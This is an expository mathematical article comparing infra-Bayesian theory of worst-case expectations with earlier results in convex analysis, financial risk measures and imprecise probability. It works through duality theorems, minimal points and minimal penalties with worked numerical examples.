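# Infra-Bayesian theorems and their earlier counterparts in convex analysis and mathematical finance

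## Two theories of worst-case expectation

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and decision for an agent that cannot describe its surroundings exactly. Alex Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy have developed it since 2020, at first in posts on AI alignment forums and later also in papers. While an ordinary Bayesian agent ranks plans by their expected value under one probability distribution, an infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of distributions, with some extra numbers attached, and ranks plans by the lowest expected value that any member of the set gives.

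Researchers outside AI studied worst-case expectations before infra-Bayesianism was developed. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived them from axioms on preference in 1989, Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them in 1991, and from 1999 mathematicians developed them again as measures of financial risk. All three draw on convex analysis, the study of convex sets and functions. Much of the basic mathematics of infra-Bayesianism closely resembles results in this literature, though the names differ and the sign is often reversed.

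### A true environment outside the hypotheses

A learning agent starts from a set of hypotheses about its environment and tries to find out which one is correct. Learning theorists call the setting realizable if one of the hypotheses is exactly true. In that case, a Bayesian agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to what actually happens. This guarantee no longer holds if none of the hypotheses is true. Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast that the known substitutes for it need strong assumptions, such as that the environment is ergodic, which means roughly that it settles into a stationary pattern.

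Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, argues that realizability is usually only a toy assumption. An algorithm can only use hypotheses that take less computation than the algorithm itself, and the world contains the agent and perhaps more complex agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a two-player version. Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may itself fall outside H, in which case at least one of them faces an opponent that no hypothesis in H describes.

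The usual remedy is an agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and compares the learner with the best strategy in a given class. Such guarantees exist for many prediction problems, but Kosoy and Pathak point out that they usually require an infeasible amount of data in reinforcement learning, where actions affect what happens next. Appel and Kosoy instead keep the assumption that some hypothesis is true but allow hypotheses to be incomplete.

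Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the agent could compute. The incomplete hypothesis "the even bits are 0" corresponds to the set of all distributions that give this event probability one. This set does not commit the agent to any prediction about the odd bits. Averaging over the set would, because the average is a single distribution with definite predictions about those bits, which may be wrong.

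A hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent values a plan by its lowest expected value over that set. Diffractor calls the imagined force that selects the worst distribution "Murphy". The lowest value is a lower bound, and the agent does better than this when nature is not adversarial. The bound's usefulness depends on how much the hypothesis excludes. If the set contains all distributions, the bound is just the plan's worst possible payoff. The agent can also hold a prior over several hypotheses and use it to average their worst-case values.

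### From measures to infradistributions

To illustrate the definitions, suppose an agent will draw a red or black ball from an urn and knows only that the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.45. Kosoy used this interval as an illustration on AXRP. A payoff function f gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. It is written as a pair with the payoff for red first, so (1, 0) is a bet that pays 1 on red and 0 on black.

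A measure m gives each outcome a nonnegative mass. If the masses add up to 1, m is a probability distribution. A measure also turns payoff functions into numbers:

m(f) = m(red)·f(red) + m(black)·f(black),

with an integral in place of the sum if there are infinitely many outcomes. For a probability distribution, m(f) is the expected value of f. A rule that takes a function and returns a number is a functional, and this one is linear: m(sf + tg) = s·m(f) + t·m(g) for all numbers s and t. Under mild continuity conditions the converse holds as well, and every linear functional that is nonnegative on nonnegative functions comes from a measure. For this reason Kosoy could describe distributions on AXRP as "gadgets for taking expected values".

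A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, and for the urn it is the interval from 0.3 to 0.45. The worst-case expectation is then

h(f) = min of p·f(red) + (1 − p)·f(black) over all p between 0.3 and 0.45.

The bet on red is worth 0.3, and the bet on black is worth 0.55, because the least favourable p for black is 0.45. These values sum to 0.85, but a person who holds both bets receives exactly 1 whatever the colour, so h(1, 1) = 1 and h is not linear. It is concave, which means that h(tf + (1 − t)g) ≥ t·h(f) + (1 − t)·h(g) for t between 0 and 1. Hedging between two bets is never worth less than the weighted average of their separate values, because the mixture is evaluated at a single p, while each bet alone is evaluated at its own least favourable p.

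In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) motivates the rule with Daniel Ellsberg's experiment. When people know nothing about the mix of red and black in an urn, they value a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black equally, but they value both less than the same bets on an urn known to be half red. No single distribution reproduces this, because under any distribution the values of the two bets add up to $100. If the probability of red can lie anywhere from ½ − t to ½ + t, each bet has a worst-case value of $100(½ − t), as observed. Kosoy also shows that considering only closed convex sets loses nothing, because replacing any set with its closed convex hull (the smallest closed convex set that contains it) doesn't change any worst case.

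Infra-Bayesian beliefs contain a-measures, which hold more information than probability distributions. An a-measure is a pair (m, b) of a measure m and a constant b ≥ 0. If m = λμ, where λ is the total mass of m and μ is a probability distribution, the a-measure's value at f is λμ(f) + b. The extra numbers, λ and b, are used for updating. Kosoy explained on AXRP that an agent who conditions each distribution in a credal set separately may afterwards prefer an action that its earlier plan ruled out. The mass λ records how probable the observed branch was beforehand. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes b as the value carried forward from the branches that the observation eliminated.

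An infradistribution is a closed convex set H of a-measures, or equally the functional

h(f) = inf over (m, b) in H of m(f) + b,

normalised so that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. As a functional it is concave, monotone (a larger f never has a smaller value) and suitably continuous, and a duality theorem allows passage between the set and the functional in both directions.

The constant b changes how the value of a bet depends on its stake. Suppose the agent takes p = 0.3 less seriously than p = 0.45, and so attaches b = 0.05 to p = 0.3. The set now runs from the a-measure with masses (0.45, 0.55) and b = 0 to the one with masses (0.3, 0.7) and b = 0.05. The bet on red is worth min(0.45, 0.35) = 0.35. At half the stake it is worth min(0.225, 0.2) = 0.2, which is more than half of 0.35. For stakes below one third, the worst case moves to p = 0.45. With a credal set, which has no constants, halving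 the payoff always halves the value.

A mass different from 1 can also break cash additivity, the property that h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every constant c. For example, suppose the first endpoint stays the same and the second becomes λ = 0.9 times the distribution (0.3, 0.7), with b = 0.1. The second endpoint's masses are then (0.27, 0.63), and the normalisation still holds, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The half-stake bet (0.5, 0) has the value min(0.225, 0.235) = 0.225. Adding a sure payment of 0.5 gives (1, 0.5), which has the value min(0.725, 0.685) = 0.685, so the payment raises the value by only 0.46. Infra-Bayesian texts call cash additivity C-additivity and do not require it of an infradistribution.

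Different sets can give the same functional h, so Appel and Kosoy make the set unique by adding every point that cannot lower any worst-case expectation. They call this upper completion. Some of the added points are sa-measures with negative parts. An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in which m may be negative in places, provided m(f) + b is nonnegative for every continuous f with values in [0, 1]. For example, m can put a mass of −0.2 on red if b = 0.2. A point in the set is minimal if it cannot be written as another point in the set plus an sa-measure. The minimal points alone determine the worst-case expectations, and in an infradistribution they are all a-measures. If they are all probability distributions with b = 0, the infradistribution is crisp and amounts to a credal set.

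### Risk measures, lower previsions and cautious preferences

In mathematical finance, the payoff function is a position, which gives a portfolio's profit or loss in each possible scenario. A risk measure ρ gives the capital that the holder must add and invest without risk to make the position acceptable. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) justified four properties and called a measure that has them coherent. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) dates the start of the theory to that paper. As formulated in *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice* (Föllmer, Schied and Weber, 2007), the four properties are that a better position needs no more capital, adding cash c reduces the requirement by c, ρ is convex, and ρ scales in proportion to the position.

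In *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, Föllmer and Schied (2002) dropped the scaling property and kept the other properties. This gives a convex risk measure, under which a position twice as large may need more than twice the capital. Marco Frittelli and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin reached the same class in *Putting order in risk measures*, also in 2002. Föllmer and colleagues regard that paper, and an earlier one by David Heath, as independent work.

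Under a continuity condition, every convex risk measure ρ can be written as a penalised worst case: −ρ(f) is the infimum of μ(f) + α(μ) over probability distributions μ, where a larger penalty α(μ) gives μ less influence on the result. The smallest penalty function that represents ρ is called the minimal penalty. The measure is coherent exactly when the minimal penalty takes only the values 0 and infinity, which admit or exclude a distribution entirely. Average Value at Risk, a common coherent measure, admits a credal set much like the urn's. At level 0.8, it admits every distribution whose density relative to a reference distribution is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the reference is a fair coin, the admitted probabilities of heads run from 0.375 to 0.625.

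Walley's basic object is the lower prevision, which assigns to each uncertain payoff the highest price a person is willing to pay for it. Walley calls a lower prevision coherent if these prices are rationally consistent with one another, and in that case they are the worst-case expectations over a credal set. For the urn, the lower prevision of the bet on red is 0.3, and the same person would sell the bet for no less than 0.45.

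The theory of maxmin expected utility starts from a person's choices and takes neither prices nor probabilities as given. Gilboa and Schmeidler considered a person who ranks acts, which are functions from states of the world to consequences. Their theorem, as stated in *Simple Proofs of the Variational and Multiple Priors Representations* (Ball, 2024), is that the ranking satisfies five axioms if and only if the person maximises the minimum expected utility over a closed convex set of probabilities. One axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either. Another, certainty independence, requires a strict preference between two acts to remain when both are mixed with the same constant act.

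Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini weakened certainty independence in 2006. In their version, when two acts are each mixed with the same constant act, the ranking of the mixtures may depend on the constant act's weight but not on which constant act it is. The resulting preferences, called variational preferences, rank acts by the minimum, over probability distributions p, of expected utility plus a penalty c(p), where c is a convex function with minimum value 0. This is the formula for a convex risk measure with its sign reversed, applied to utilities instead of money, and Föllmer and colleagues derive the economic theorem from the financial one.

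### The sign rule and a dictionary

A risk measure ρ gives the capital a position needs, and an infradistribution h gives the position's value, so the two can be compared by setting h = −ρ. This sign change turns a convex, decreasing function into a concave, increasing one. In the urn with the plain credal set, the bet on red has h = 0.3 and hence ρ = −0.3, so the holder could withdraw 0.3 and still have an acceptable position. An obligation to pay 1 on red is the position (−1, 0), which has h = −0.45 and therefore needs 0.45 in capital.

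| Infra-Bayesian term | Convex risk measures | Imprecise probability and decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| outcome | scenario | state of the world |
| utility function f, with values in [0, 1] | position | gamble, or the utilities of an act |
| measure m of total mass 1 | probabilistic model | probability p |
| constant b | penalty α(μ) | cost c(p) |
| worst-case expectation h(f) | −ρ(f) | lower prevision, or value of an act |
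| crisp infradistribution | coherent risk measure | credal set |
| C-additivity | cash additivity, cash invariance, translation invariance | constant additivity |

Föllmer and colleagues use "scenario" for a single outcome, while Artzner and colleagues also speak of generalised scenarios, which are probability measures. In the row for b, if a set contains the same μ with several constants, the minimal penalty of μ corresponds to the smallest of them.

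Even with the signs aligned, the two classes of functionals differ. Financial positions can take negative values and values above 1, while infradistributions are defined only on continuous functions into [0, 1]. On that domain, every convex risk measure with ρ(0) = 0 yields an infradistribution, because monotonicity and cash additivity imply the required normalisation and continuity. But some infradistributions, such as the urn belief with λ = 0.9, match no convex risk measure. Results about infradistributions can therefore cover more functionals than their financial counterparts, but on a narrower domain.

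### How to judge priority

To decide whether an infra-Bayesian theorem is new, we compare its hypotheses, conclusion and proof with those of the nearest earlier theorem. The hypotheses include the space of outcomes, the class of payoff functions and the kind of continuity, and differences in these can matter a good deal. For example, without the continuity condition mentioned above, the representation of a convex risk measure needs finitely additive probabilities, which are weaker objects than ordinary measures. The proof matters less for priority. Ball's note proves the theorems of 1989 and 2006 with little more than the Hahn–Banach theorem, a basic result on extending linear functionals, so it gives new proofs of known theorems.

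Each comparison ends in one of three verdicts. "Restatement" means the same theorem up to notation. For example, Kosoy's remark that a set and its closed convex hull have the same worst cases restates a standard fact of convex analysis. "Variant" means a known theorem under changed hypotheses, such as a result on cash-additive functionals extended to functionals without that property. "No counterpart found" means that a search found no earlier version.

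This last verdict rests on a search, so it does not prove that a theorem is new. Searches depend on names, and concepts in this area often have several. Cash additivity has at least four, and Ball uses a restricted form of it called "vertical invariance". Infra-Bayesian terms have also changed. The "imprecise bandits" of Kosoy's 2024 thesis are called "robust bandits" in her 2026 paper with Pathak. An equivalent theorem may appear in a paper on insurance premiums or robust statistics whose title and abstract share no term with the infra-Bayesian version.

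## Recovering the set from the functional: Fenchel–Moreau duality

Minimising m(f) + b over the a-measures (m, b) in the set H gives the functional h, which assigns each payoff function f its worst-case value. The reverse problem is to recover H from these values. The Fenchel–Moreau theorem of convex analysis provides a general solution. Appel and Kosoy's duality theorems apply this theorem to particular spaces of functions, and the penalised representation of convex risk measures rests on the same idea.

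### Lines above a concave graph

Under the urn belief that attaches b = 0.05 to p = 0.3, a stake s on red has the value min(0.45s, 0.3s + 0.05). This value rises with slope 0.45 until s = 1/3, where it equals 0.15, and then with slope 0.3 until s = 1.

Suppose we know only the graph and that all masses add up to 1. A line that never drops below the graph represents a possible a-measure. Its slope is the mass on red, and its height at s = 0 is the constant b. A line with slope 0.4 stays on or above the corner only if b is at least 0.15 − 0.4/3 = 1/60. The original set contains the a-measure with masses (0.4, 0.6) and b = 1/60, which lies one third of the way along the segment between the two endpoints.

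With payoff functions in place of stakes, hyperplanes take the place of lines. Each pair (m, b) defines an affine function, m(f) + b. Its graph supports the graph of h if it never falls below it and touches it somewhere. For a given m, the smallest constant that keeps m(f) + b from falling below h is

h*(m) = sup over f of h(f) − m(f).

Up to a choice of signs, this is what convex analysts call the conjugate of h. The Fenchel–Moreau theorem concerns functions on a vector space with a locally convex topology, which is a notion of convergence under which hyperplanes can separate points from closed convex sets. Let h be a function on such a space that may take the value −∞, though not everywhere, and never takes the value +∞. Then

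h(f) = inf over m of m(f) + h*(m), for every f,

with m ranging over the continuous linear functionals, if and only if h is concave and upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity means that h may jump up at a limit but not down.

The left side can't exceed the right, because we chose h*(m) so that every affine function lies on or above h. To show that they are equal, take any t above h(f). The points on or below the graph of h form a closed convex set that doesn't contain (f, t), so by the Hahn–Banach theorem some hyperplane separates the two. If h(f) is finite, this hyperplane can't be vertical, because the set contains a point directly below (f, t). The hyperplane is therefore the graph of an affine function that lies above h everywhere and below t at f. Since t can be as close to h(f) as we like, the infimum equals h(f). Points where h is −∞ need a small extra argument.

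The topology determines which linear functionals are continuous, and so which objects m can appear. Ball uses no topology on acts and writes the functional as the minimum of the affine functionals that dominate it, each of which is an expectation plus a constant. The probabilities in these expectations may be only finitely additive, meaning that the probability of an infinite union of disjoint events can differ from the sum of their probabilities. An infradistribution contains only ordinary measures, so its duality theorem has to exclude those that are only finitely additive.

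### The theorem for compact spaces

Appel and Kosoy first proved duality for a compact metric space X, such as a finite set or the set of infinite bit strings, and for continuous payoff functions with values in [0, 1]. If H is an infradistribution, its functional h is concave, monotone and uniformly continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Conversely, every functional with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution,

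H = {(m, b): b ≥ sup over f of h(f) − m(f)}.

Appel and Kosoy set h to −∞ for functions that take values outside [0, 1], so the supremum runs only over functions with values in that interval. They also prove that the total masses λ of the minimal points have a common bound exactly when h is Lipschitz, meaning that h changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in f.

Appel and Kosoy write the same condition as b ≥ (h′)*(m), where h′(f) = −h(−f). They use h′ because the usual conjugate applies to convex functions. That conjugate is the supremum over g of m(g) − h′(g) = m(g) + h(−g). Substituting f = −g gives the supremum over f of h(f) − m(f). They call the result Legendre–Fenchel duality, after another name for the conjugate.

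The functional half of the theorem follows from the Fenchel–Moreau theorem. On a compact space, the continuous linear functionals on continuous functions are exactly the countably additive signed measures, so measures that are only finitely additive do not arise. The functional h is upper semicontinuous because it is uniformly continuous on the functions into [0, 1] and equals −∞ elsewhere. Hence h(f) is the infimum of m(f) + h*(m) over signed measures m.

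Monotonicity then makes the negative parts unnecessary. Suppose (m, b) is in H, and m has total mass −n on the region where it is negative. Let g equal 1 on that region and f elsewhere, up to a small error that keeps g continuous. Monotonicity gives h(f) ≤ h(g), and h(g) ≤ m(g) + b because (m, b) is in H. As the error goes to zero, this bound becomes h(f) ≤ m⁺(f) − n + b, where m⁺ is the positive part of m. So (m⁺, b − n) is also in H, and its value at every f is no higher than that of (m, b). At f = 0 the inequality gives b − n ≥ 0, so the new pair is an a-measure.

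To see why the set is unique, take a pair outside H. By the Hahn–Banach theorem there are a continuous function f and a number c such that m(f) + cb is lower at this pair than anywhere in H. H already contains every sum of one of its points and an sa-measure, so m(f) + cb can't be negative at any sa-measure. If it were, adding large multiples of that sa-measure would push the values within H below any bound. Three sa-measures are enough to pin down f:

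- a zero measure with b = 1 gives c ≥ 0,
- a mass of 1 at a point x with b = 0 gives f(x) ≥ 0,
- a mass of −1 at x with b = 1 gives f(x) ≤ c.

So f/c is a payoff function into [0, 1], and the excluded pair gives it a lower value than h does, so adding that pair to H would change h. Appel and Kosoy need sa-measures here because a-measures alone would not give the upper bound f(x) ≤ c.

### The same supremum as a minimal penalty

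Let μ be a probability distribution and set h = −ρ. Then

h(f) − μ(f) = −ρ(f) − μ(f) = μ(−f) − ρ(f),

and taking the supremum over f gives

h*(μ) = sup over f of μ(−f) − ρ(f).

The right-hand side is Föllmer and Schied's formula for the minimal penalty of μ. Since μ(−f) is the expected loss of the position f under μ, the minimal penalty is the largest amount by which a position's expected loss under μ exceeds its required capital.

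Another form of the formula takes the supremum of μ(−f) over acceptable positions only, those with ρ(f) ≤ 0. The two forms agree because adding ρ(f) in cash to any position f makes its risk exactly zero and changes its expected loss to μ(−f) − ρ(f). This step requires cash additivity, which some infradistributions lack, so the second form doesn't carry over to all of them.

Cash additivity is also why risk measures involve only probability distributions. Suppose h is cash additive with h(0) = 0, and m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every bounded function f, where m has total mass λ. Setting f equal to a constant c gives λc + b ≥ c for every real c. Taking c large and positive gives λ ≥ 1, and taking c large and negative gives λ ≤ 1. Without cash additivity, the same duality gives measures with other total masses.

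The entropic risk measure is a standard example whose penalty we can compute by hand. On two outcomes with reference distribution (½, ½), its negative is

h(f) = −ln(½e^(−f₁) + ½e^(−f₂)).

To find the penalty of μ = (μ₁, μ₂), we maximise h(f) − μ₁f₁ − μ₂f₂. The derivatives vanish at f₁ = −ln(2μ₁) and f₂ = −ln(2μ₂). At this point the expression inside the logarithm is μ₁ + μ₂ = 1, so h(f) = 0, and the remaining terms give

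h*(μ) = μ₁ ln(2μ₁) + μ₂ ln(2μ₂).

This is the relative entropy of μ with respect to (½, ½), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is 0 at (½, ½) and rises to ln 2, about 0.693, when one outcome is certain.

For f = (0, 1), the formula for h gives about 0.380. Under the reference distribution, the expected value of f is 0.5 and there is no penalty. The more pessimistic distribution (0.9, 0.1) lowers the expected value to 0.1 but has a penalty of 0.368, for a total of 0.468. The minimum is at about (0.731, 0.269), where the expected value of 0.269 and the penalty of 0.111 add up to 0.380.

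Restricting payoffs to [0, 1] can lower the supremum. For μ = (0.9, 0.1), the maximising f has payoffs that differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, so no constant shift can bring both into [0, 1]. The best allowed function is (0, 1), which gives 0.380 − 0.1 = 0.280. The compact-space theorem therefore assigns this distribution the constant 0.280, while the financial penalty is 0.368. Both values give the same h on functions into [0, 1].

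For credal sets the gap can be infinite. The distribution (½, ½) lies outside the urn's interval from 0.3 to 0.45. A bet of size t on black has an expected value of 0.5t under (½, ½) and a worst-case value of 0.55t, a difference of 0.05t. In finance t can grow without limit, so the penalty is infinite. If payoffs are at most 1, the penalty is 0.05. So the constants in the compact-space theorem can take values other than 0 and infinity, the only penalties a coherent risk measure can have. They match the minimal penalty exactly only if both are computed over the same class of functions.

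### Spaces that are not compact

Appel and Kosoy's second duality theorem allows all bounded continuous payoff functions, including negative ones. The space X may be any Polish space, meaning a space with a countable dense subset whose topology comes from a complete metric. The natural numbers and the real line are examples.

H contains no signed measures in this setting. If m(g) were negative for some nonnegative g, then m(tg) + b would be negative for large t, but monotonicity requires h(tg) ≥ 0. Every member of H is therefore an a-measure, and upper completion only raises b.

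The formula for H stays the same, but the functional must now satisfy five conditions. It must be monotone, concave, normalised and Lipschitz, and it must have compact almost-support. This last condition requires that for every ε > 0 there is a compact set C such that

|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε · sup |f − g|

whenever f and g agree on C. For the expectation under a single probability distribution, this means that all but ε of the probability lies in C. On the side of sets, the corresponding infradistributions are those whose measures m form a relatively compact family, one contained in a compact set of measures.

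Appel and Kosoy show that the set of measures is relatively compact if and only if the Lipschitz condition and compact almost-support both hold. This follows by a short argument from Prokhorov's theorem. Under that theorem, a family of measures on a Polish space is relatively compact exactly when the total masses have a common bound and the family is tight, meaning that for each ε > 0 there is a compact set C such that every measure in the family assigns mass at most ε to the complement of C.

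Let L be the Lipschitz constant of h and let (m, b) be in H. At the constant function −t, the inequality m(f) + b ≥ h(f) gives −tλ + b ≥ −Lt, so λ ≤ L + b/t. Letting t → ∞ gives λ ≤ L. For tightness, let g be a continuous function into [0, 1] that vanishes on C. Compact almost-support gives −t·m(g) + b ≥ h(−tg) ≥ −εt, so m(g) ≤ ε + b/t, and letting t → ∞ again gives m(g) ≤ ε. Since g can be close to 1 almost everywhere outside C, the mass outside C is at most ε.

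Conversely, suppose every measure has mass at most ε outside C. If f and g agree on C, replacing g by f changes each m(f) + b by at most ε · sup |f − g|, so the infimum also changes by at most that amount.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. On the natural numbers, let h(f) be the limit inferior of f(n), the lowest value that f keeps returning to or approaching as n grows. This functional is concave, monotone, normalised and Lipschitz. For each n, h assigns the value 1 to the function that is 0 up to n and 1 afterwards, so any representing pair (m, b) satisfies m({n + 1, n + 2, …}) + b ≥ 1. As n grows, the first term tends to 0 for every ordinary measure, so b ≥ 1. But then every pair gives the zero function a value of at least 1, whereas h(0) = 0. Ordinary measures therefore can't represent h, although finitely additive probabilities can.

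Appel later used this example to explain an error in the proof of the Polish-space theorem. The proof used uniform convergence, under which many continuous linear functionals on a non-compact space are not measures. It should have used the strict topology, in which a sequence of functions converges if the functions share a common bound and converge uniformly on every compact set.

The theorem still holds, because compact almost-support excludes the limit inferior. A function that is 0 on a finite set C and 1 outside it agrees with the zero function on C, but their limits inferior differ by 1. *LBIT Proofs 6*, one of the theorem's accompanying proof pages, contains an argument that h respects this kind of convergence. There is also a direct repair, since a supporting linear functional from the Hahn–Banach theorem satisfies the same bound m(g) ≤ ε as above, and a positive functional with this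 property comes from an ordinary measure.

In Appel's corrected theory, a monotone, concave functional h with Lipschitz constant 1 and h(0) ≥ 0 is an infimum over a-measures exactly when it respects decreasing limits. This means that if functions decrease to f at every point, their values under h decrease to h(f). Continuity in the strict topology is a stronger property, equivalent to a weaker form of compact almost-support in which C may depend on a bound on the size of f and g.

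The weaker form matters for the comparison with finance, because the original condition excludes the entropic risk measure on infinitely many outcomes. Let outcome n have reference probability 2^(−n), and let f be −100 on outcome 10 and 0 elsewhere. Outcome 10 has probability 1/1024, yet h(f) is about −93.1. So h changes by about 0.93 per unit of payoff, and this ratio approaches 1 as the loss grows. The ratio also approaches 1 for every other outcome, so no finite set C satisfies the original condition when ε is small.

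The representing measures also fail to lie in a compact set. The distribution concentrated on outcome n has the finite penalty n ln 2, so H contains all these distributions, and their mass moves off to infinity as n grows. Appel's weaker condition requires only that, for each bound, the minimal points with b below that bound form a relatively compact family. The distributions whose relative entropy stays below a bound do form one, so the entropic functional qualifies. Any tightness condition meant to include the entropic risk measure has to apply to each level of the penalty separately. For credal sets, every penalty that matters is 0, so the two forms of the condition agree.

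### Earlier theorems under other hypotheses

The closest earlier theorem for the compact case comes from imprecise probability. In *Convex Imprecise Previsions for Risk Measurement*, Pelessoni and Vicig consider a person who names a highest buying price P(X) for each uncertain quantity X in a set D. Suppose this person buys X₁, …, Xₙ in nonnegative amounts that add up to 1 and sells one unit of X₀, all at the stated prices. The prices are weakly convex if no such combination guarantees a loss bounded away from zero, and convex if P(0) = 0 as well. Walley's coherence is stricter because it rules out such a loss for all nonnegative amounts, even when the total bought differs from the amount sold.

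If D is a vector space that contains the constants, weak convexity is equivalent to concavity, monotonicity and cash additivity. With the sign reversed, these are Föllmer and Schied's axioms for convex risk measures. The definition also makes sense for sets D with no structure at all. Pelessoni and Vicig's generalised envelope theorem states that P is convex if and only if

P(X) = min over Q of Q(X) + α(Q), with min α = 0,

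where Q ranges over some set of linear previsions, which are expectations under finitely additive probabilities.

Their proof constructs supporting hyperplanes. For each X₀ in D, they subtract X₀ from every quantity and P(X₀) from every price. The shifted prices avoid a sure loss, so a theorem of Walley's gives a linear prevision Q that is at least as high as all of them. Setting α(Q) = P(X₀) − Q(X₀) gives an affine function that touches P at X₀. Pelessoni and Vicig illustrate the theorem with an investor whose capital requirement grows faster once the holding passes a certain size. The graph has two straight pieces, and two linear previsions with different penalties represent it, much as two a-measures represent the urn's graph.

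This theorem covers much of the compact-space theorem. Let D be the set of continuous functions from X into [0, 1]. Suppose an infradistribution h is cash additive on D, meaning that h(f + c) = h(f) + c whenever f and the shifted function f + c both lie in D. Then monotonicity gives h(f) − h(g) ≤ sup(f − g), and this inequality and concavity make h a convex lower prevision on D. On a compact space, linear previsions on continuous functions are ordinary probability distributions, so Pelessoni and Vicig's result gives the representation of every cash-additive infradistribution on exactly the functions that Appel and Kosoy use.

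The names make this match easy to miss. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2004), a companion paper from the proceedings of a 2003 conference, uses "convex" for the larger class and "centered convex" for the subclass with P(0) = 0.

| Theorem | Payoff functions | Cash additivity | Representing objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Föllmer and Schied | bounded positions | required | finitely additive probabilities, or ordinary ones under a continuity condition |
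| Pelessoni and Vicig | any set of bounded functions that contains 0 | follows from the definition | finitely additive probabilities |
| Ball | functions with finitely many values | required in a restricted form | finitely additive probabilities |
| Appel and Kosoy, compact space | continuous functions into [0, 1] | not required | measures of any total mass, with constants |
| Appel and Kosoy, Polish space | bounded continuous functions | not required | a relatively compact family of measures, with constants |

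For cash-additive functionals, the representation in the compact-space theorem restates Pelessoni and Vicig's envelope theorem. The full theorem is a variant that drops cash additivity, which allows measures with total mass other than 1, and identifies one canonical set for each functional. Neither change needs a new method, because the Fenchel–Moreau theorem does not assume cash additivity and the conjugate it uses already determines a canonical set.

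The Polish-space theorem is also a variant. It applies the same duality to bounded continuous functions and adds a condition that keeps the representing measures tight. The equivalence between this condition and relative compactness is a variant of Prokhorov's theorem, stated in terms of the functional instead of the measures.

The Polish-space theorem may have appeared earlier, in exactly the same form, in mathematical finance. The most likely sources are Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin's 2002 paper, Andrzej Ruszczyński and Alexander Shapiro's *Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (2006), and the work of Patrick Cheridito, Michael Kupper and Ludovic Tangpi on increasing convex functionals and countably additive measures. The last matters most, because a result for increasing functionals that doesn't assume cash additivity could fully cover Appel and Kosoy's theorem. The theorem's classification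 would then change from variant to restatement.

### Duality for data types

Appel and Kosoy later extended the duality to domain theory, the branch of mathematics that models the data types of programming languages such as Haskell. A domain is a partially ordered space in which higher points carry more information, so an unfinished computation lies below its possible results. The functions on a domain may take the value +∞, and subtracting one from another can destroy the kind of continuity the theory requires. The functions therefore don't form a vector space, so the usual separation by hyperplanes is not available.

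Appel found a replacement in Walter Roth's Hahn–Banach theorems for locally convex cones, where elements can be added and multiplied by nonnegative numbers but not necessarily subtracted. Appel adapted Roth's proof by adding the hypothesis that the concave functional is Scott continuous, meaning that it preserves increasing limits. The resulting theorem states that if such a functional lies below a convex one, some Scott-continuous affine functional lies between them. It follows that, on a suitable class of domains, every concave functional of the infra-Bayesian kind is the infimum of the affine functionals above it.

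## Minimal points and minimal penalties

The duality theorems match each functional h with exactly one set H, but many smaller sets also produce h. For the urn, the two distributions (0.3, 0.7) and (0.45, 0.55) give the same worst-case values as the whole interval, because expected value is linear in p and so has its minimum at an end of the interval. An agent who holds only these two distributions therefore ranks all plans the same way as an agent who holds the whole interval. Appel and Kosoy want beliefs to count as different only if some payoff function has different values under them, so they need a rule for choosing one set from each family of equivalent sets.

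Infra-Bayesianism uses the largest set, called the upper completion, and identifies it by its minimal points. In mathematical finance, the minimal penalty both determines the corresponding set and describes it. How closely the two constructions agree depends on which payoff functions the theory allows.

### Points that are free to add

Let X be a compact metric space, and let payoff functions take values in [0, 1]. If (m, b) belongs to a set B and (m*, b*) is an sa-measure, the sum of the two has the value

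m(f) + b + m*(f) + b*

at f. By the definition of an sa-measure, m*(f) + b* is never negative, so the sum can join B without lowering any worst case. The upper completion of B consists of all such sums.

A pair (m*, b*) is an sa-measure exactly when b* is at least the total negative mass of m*. This is because, among functions f into [0, 1], m*(f) is smallest when f is 1 where m* is negative and 0 elsewhere, and continuous functions can bring m*(f) arbitrarily close to that minimum. With two outcomes, and with δᵢ denoting a mass of 1 on outcome i, every sa-measure is a sum of nonnegative multiples of four basic ones. Two of them, (δ₁, 0) and (δ₂, 0), add mass to an outcome. The other two, (−δ₁, 1) and (−δ₂, 1), remove mass and add an equal constant, which is enough to compensate because no payoff exceeds 1.

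Some other points might also be harmless. For a given point M, there could be a member of B with a value at least as low at every f, but a different member for different f. Appel and Kosoy prove that this yields nothing new: if B is closed and convex, every harmless point is already in the upper completion. Otherwise, the separation argument from the uniqueness proof for H would give a payoff function at which M has a lower value than every member of B. The step from a separating functional to a payoff function is Appel and Kosoy's first theorem. It states that every continuous linear functional φ that is nonnegative on all sa-measures has the form

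φ(m, b) = c·(m(f) + b),

with c ≥ 0 and f a continuous function into [0, 1].

Here c = φ(0, 1) and f(x) = φ(δₓ, 0)/c, and the uniqueness proof already gave the bounds 0 ≤ f ≤ 1. We still have to rule out c = 0 for a nonzero φ. Suppose c = 0, and let m be any measure. Both (m, 0) and (−m, b) are sa-measures if b is large enough, so φ(m, 0) ≥ 0 and −φ(m, 0) ≥ 0. So φ is zero on every measure, and therefore everywhere. If c is positive, f is continuous, because δₓ changes continuously with x in the weak topology that Appel and Kosoy use.

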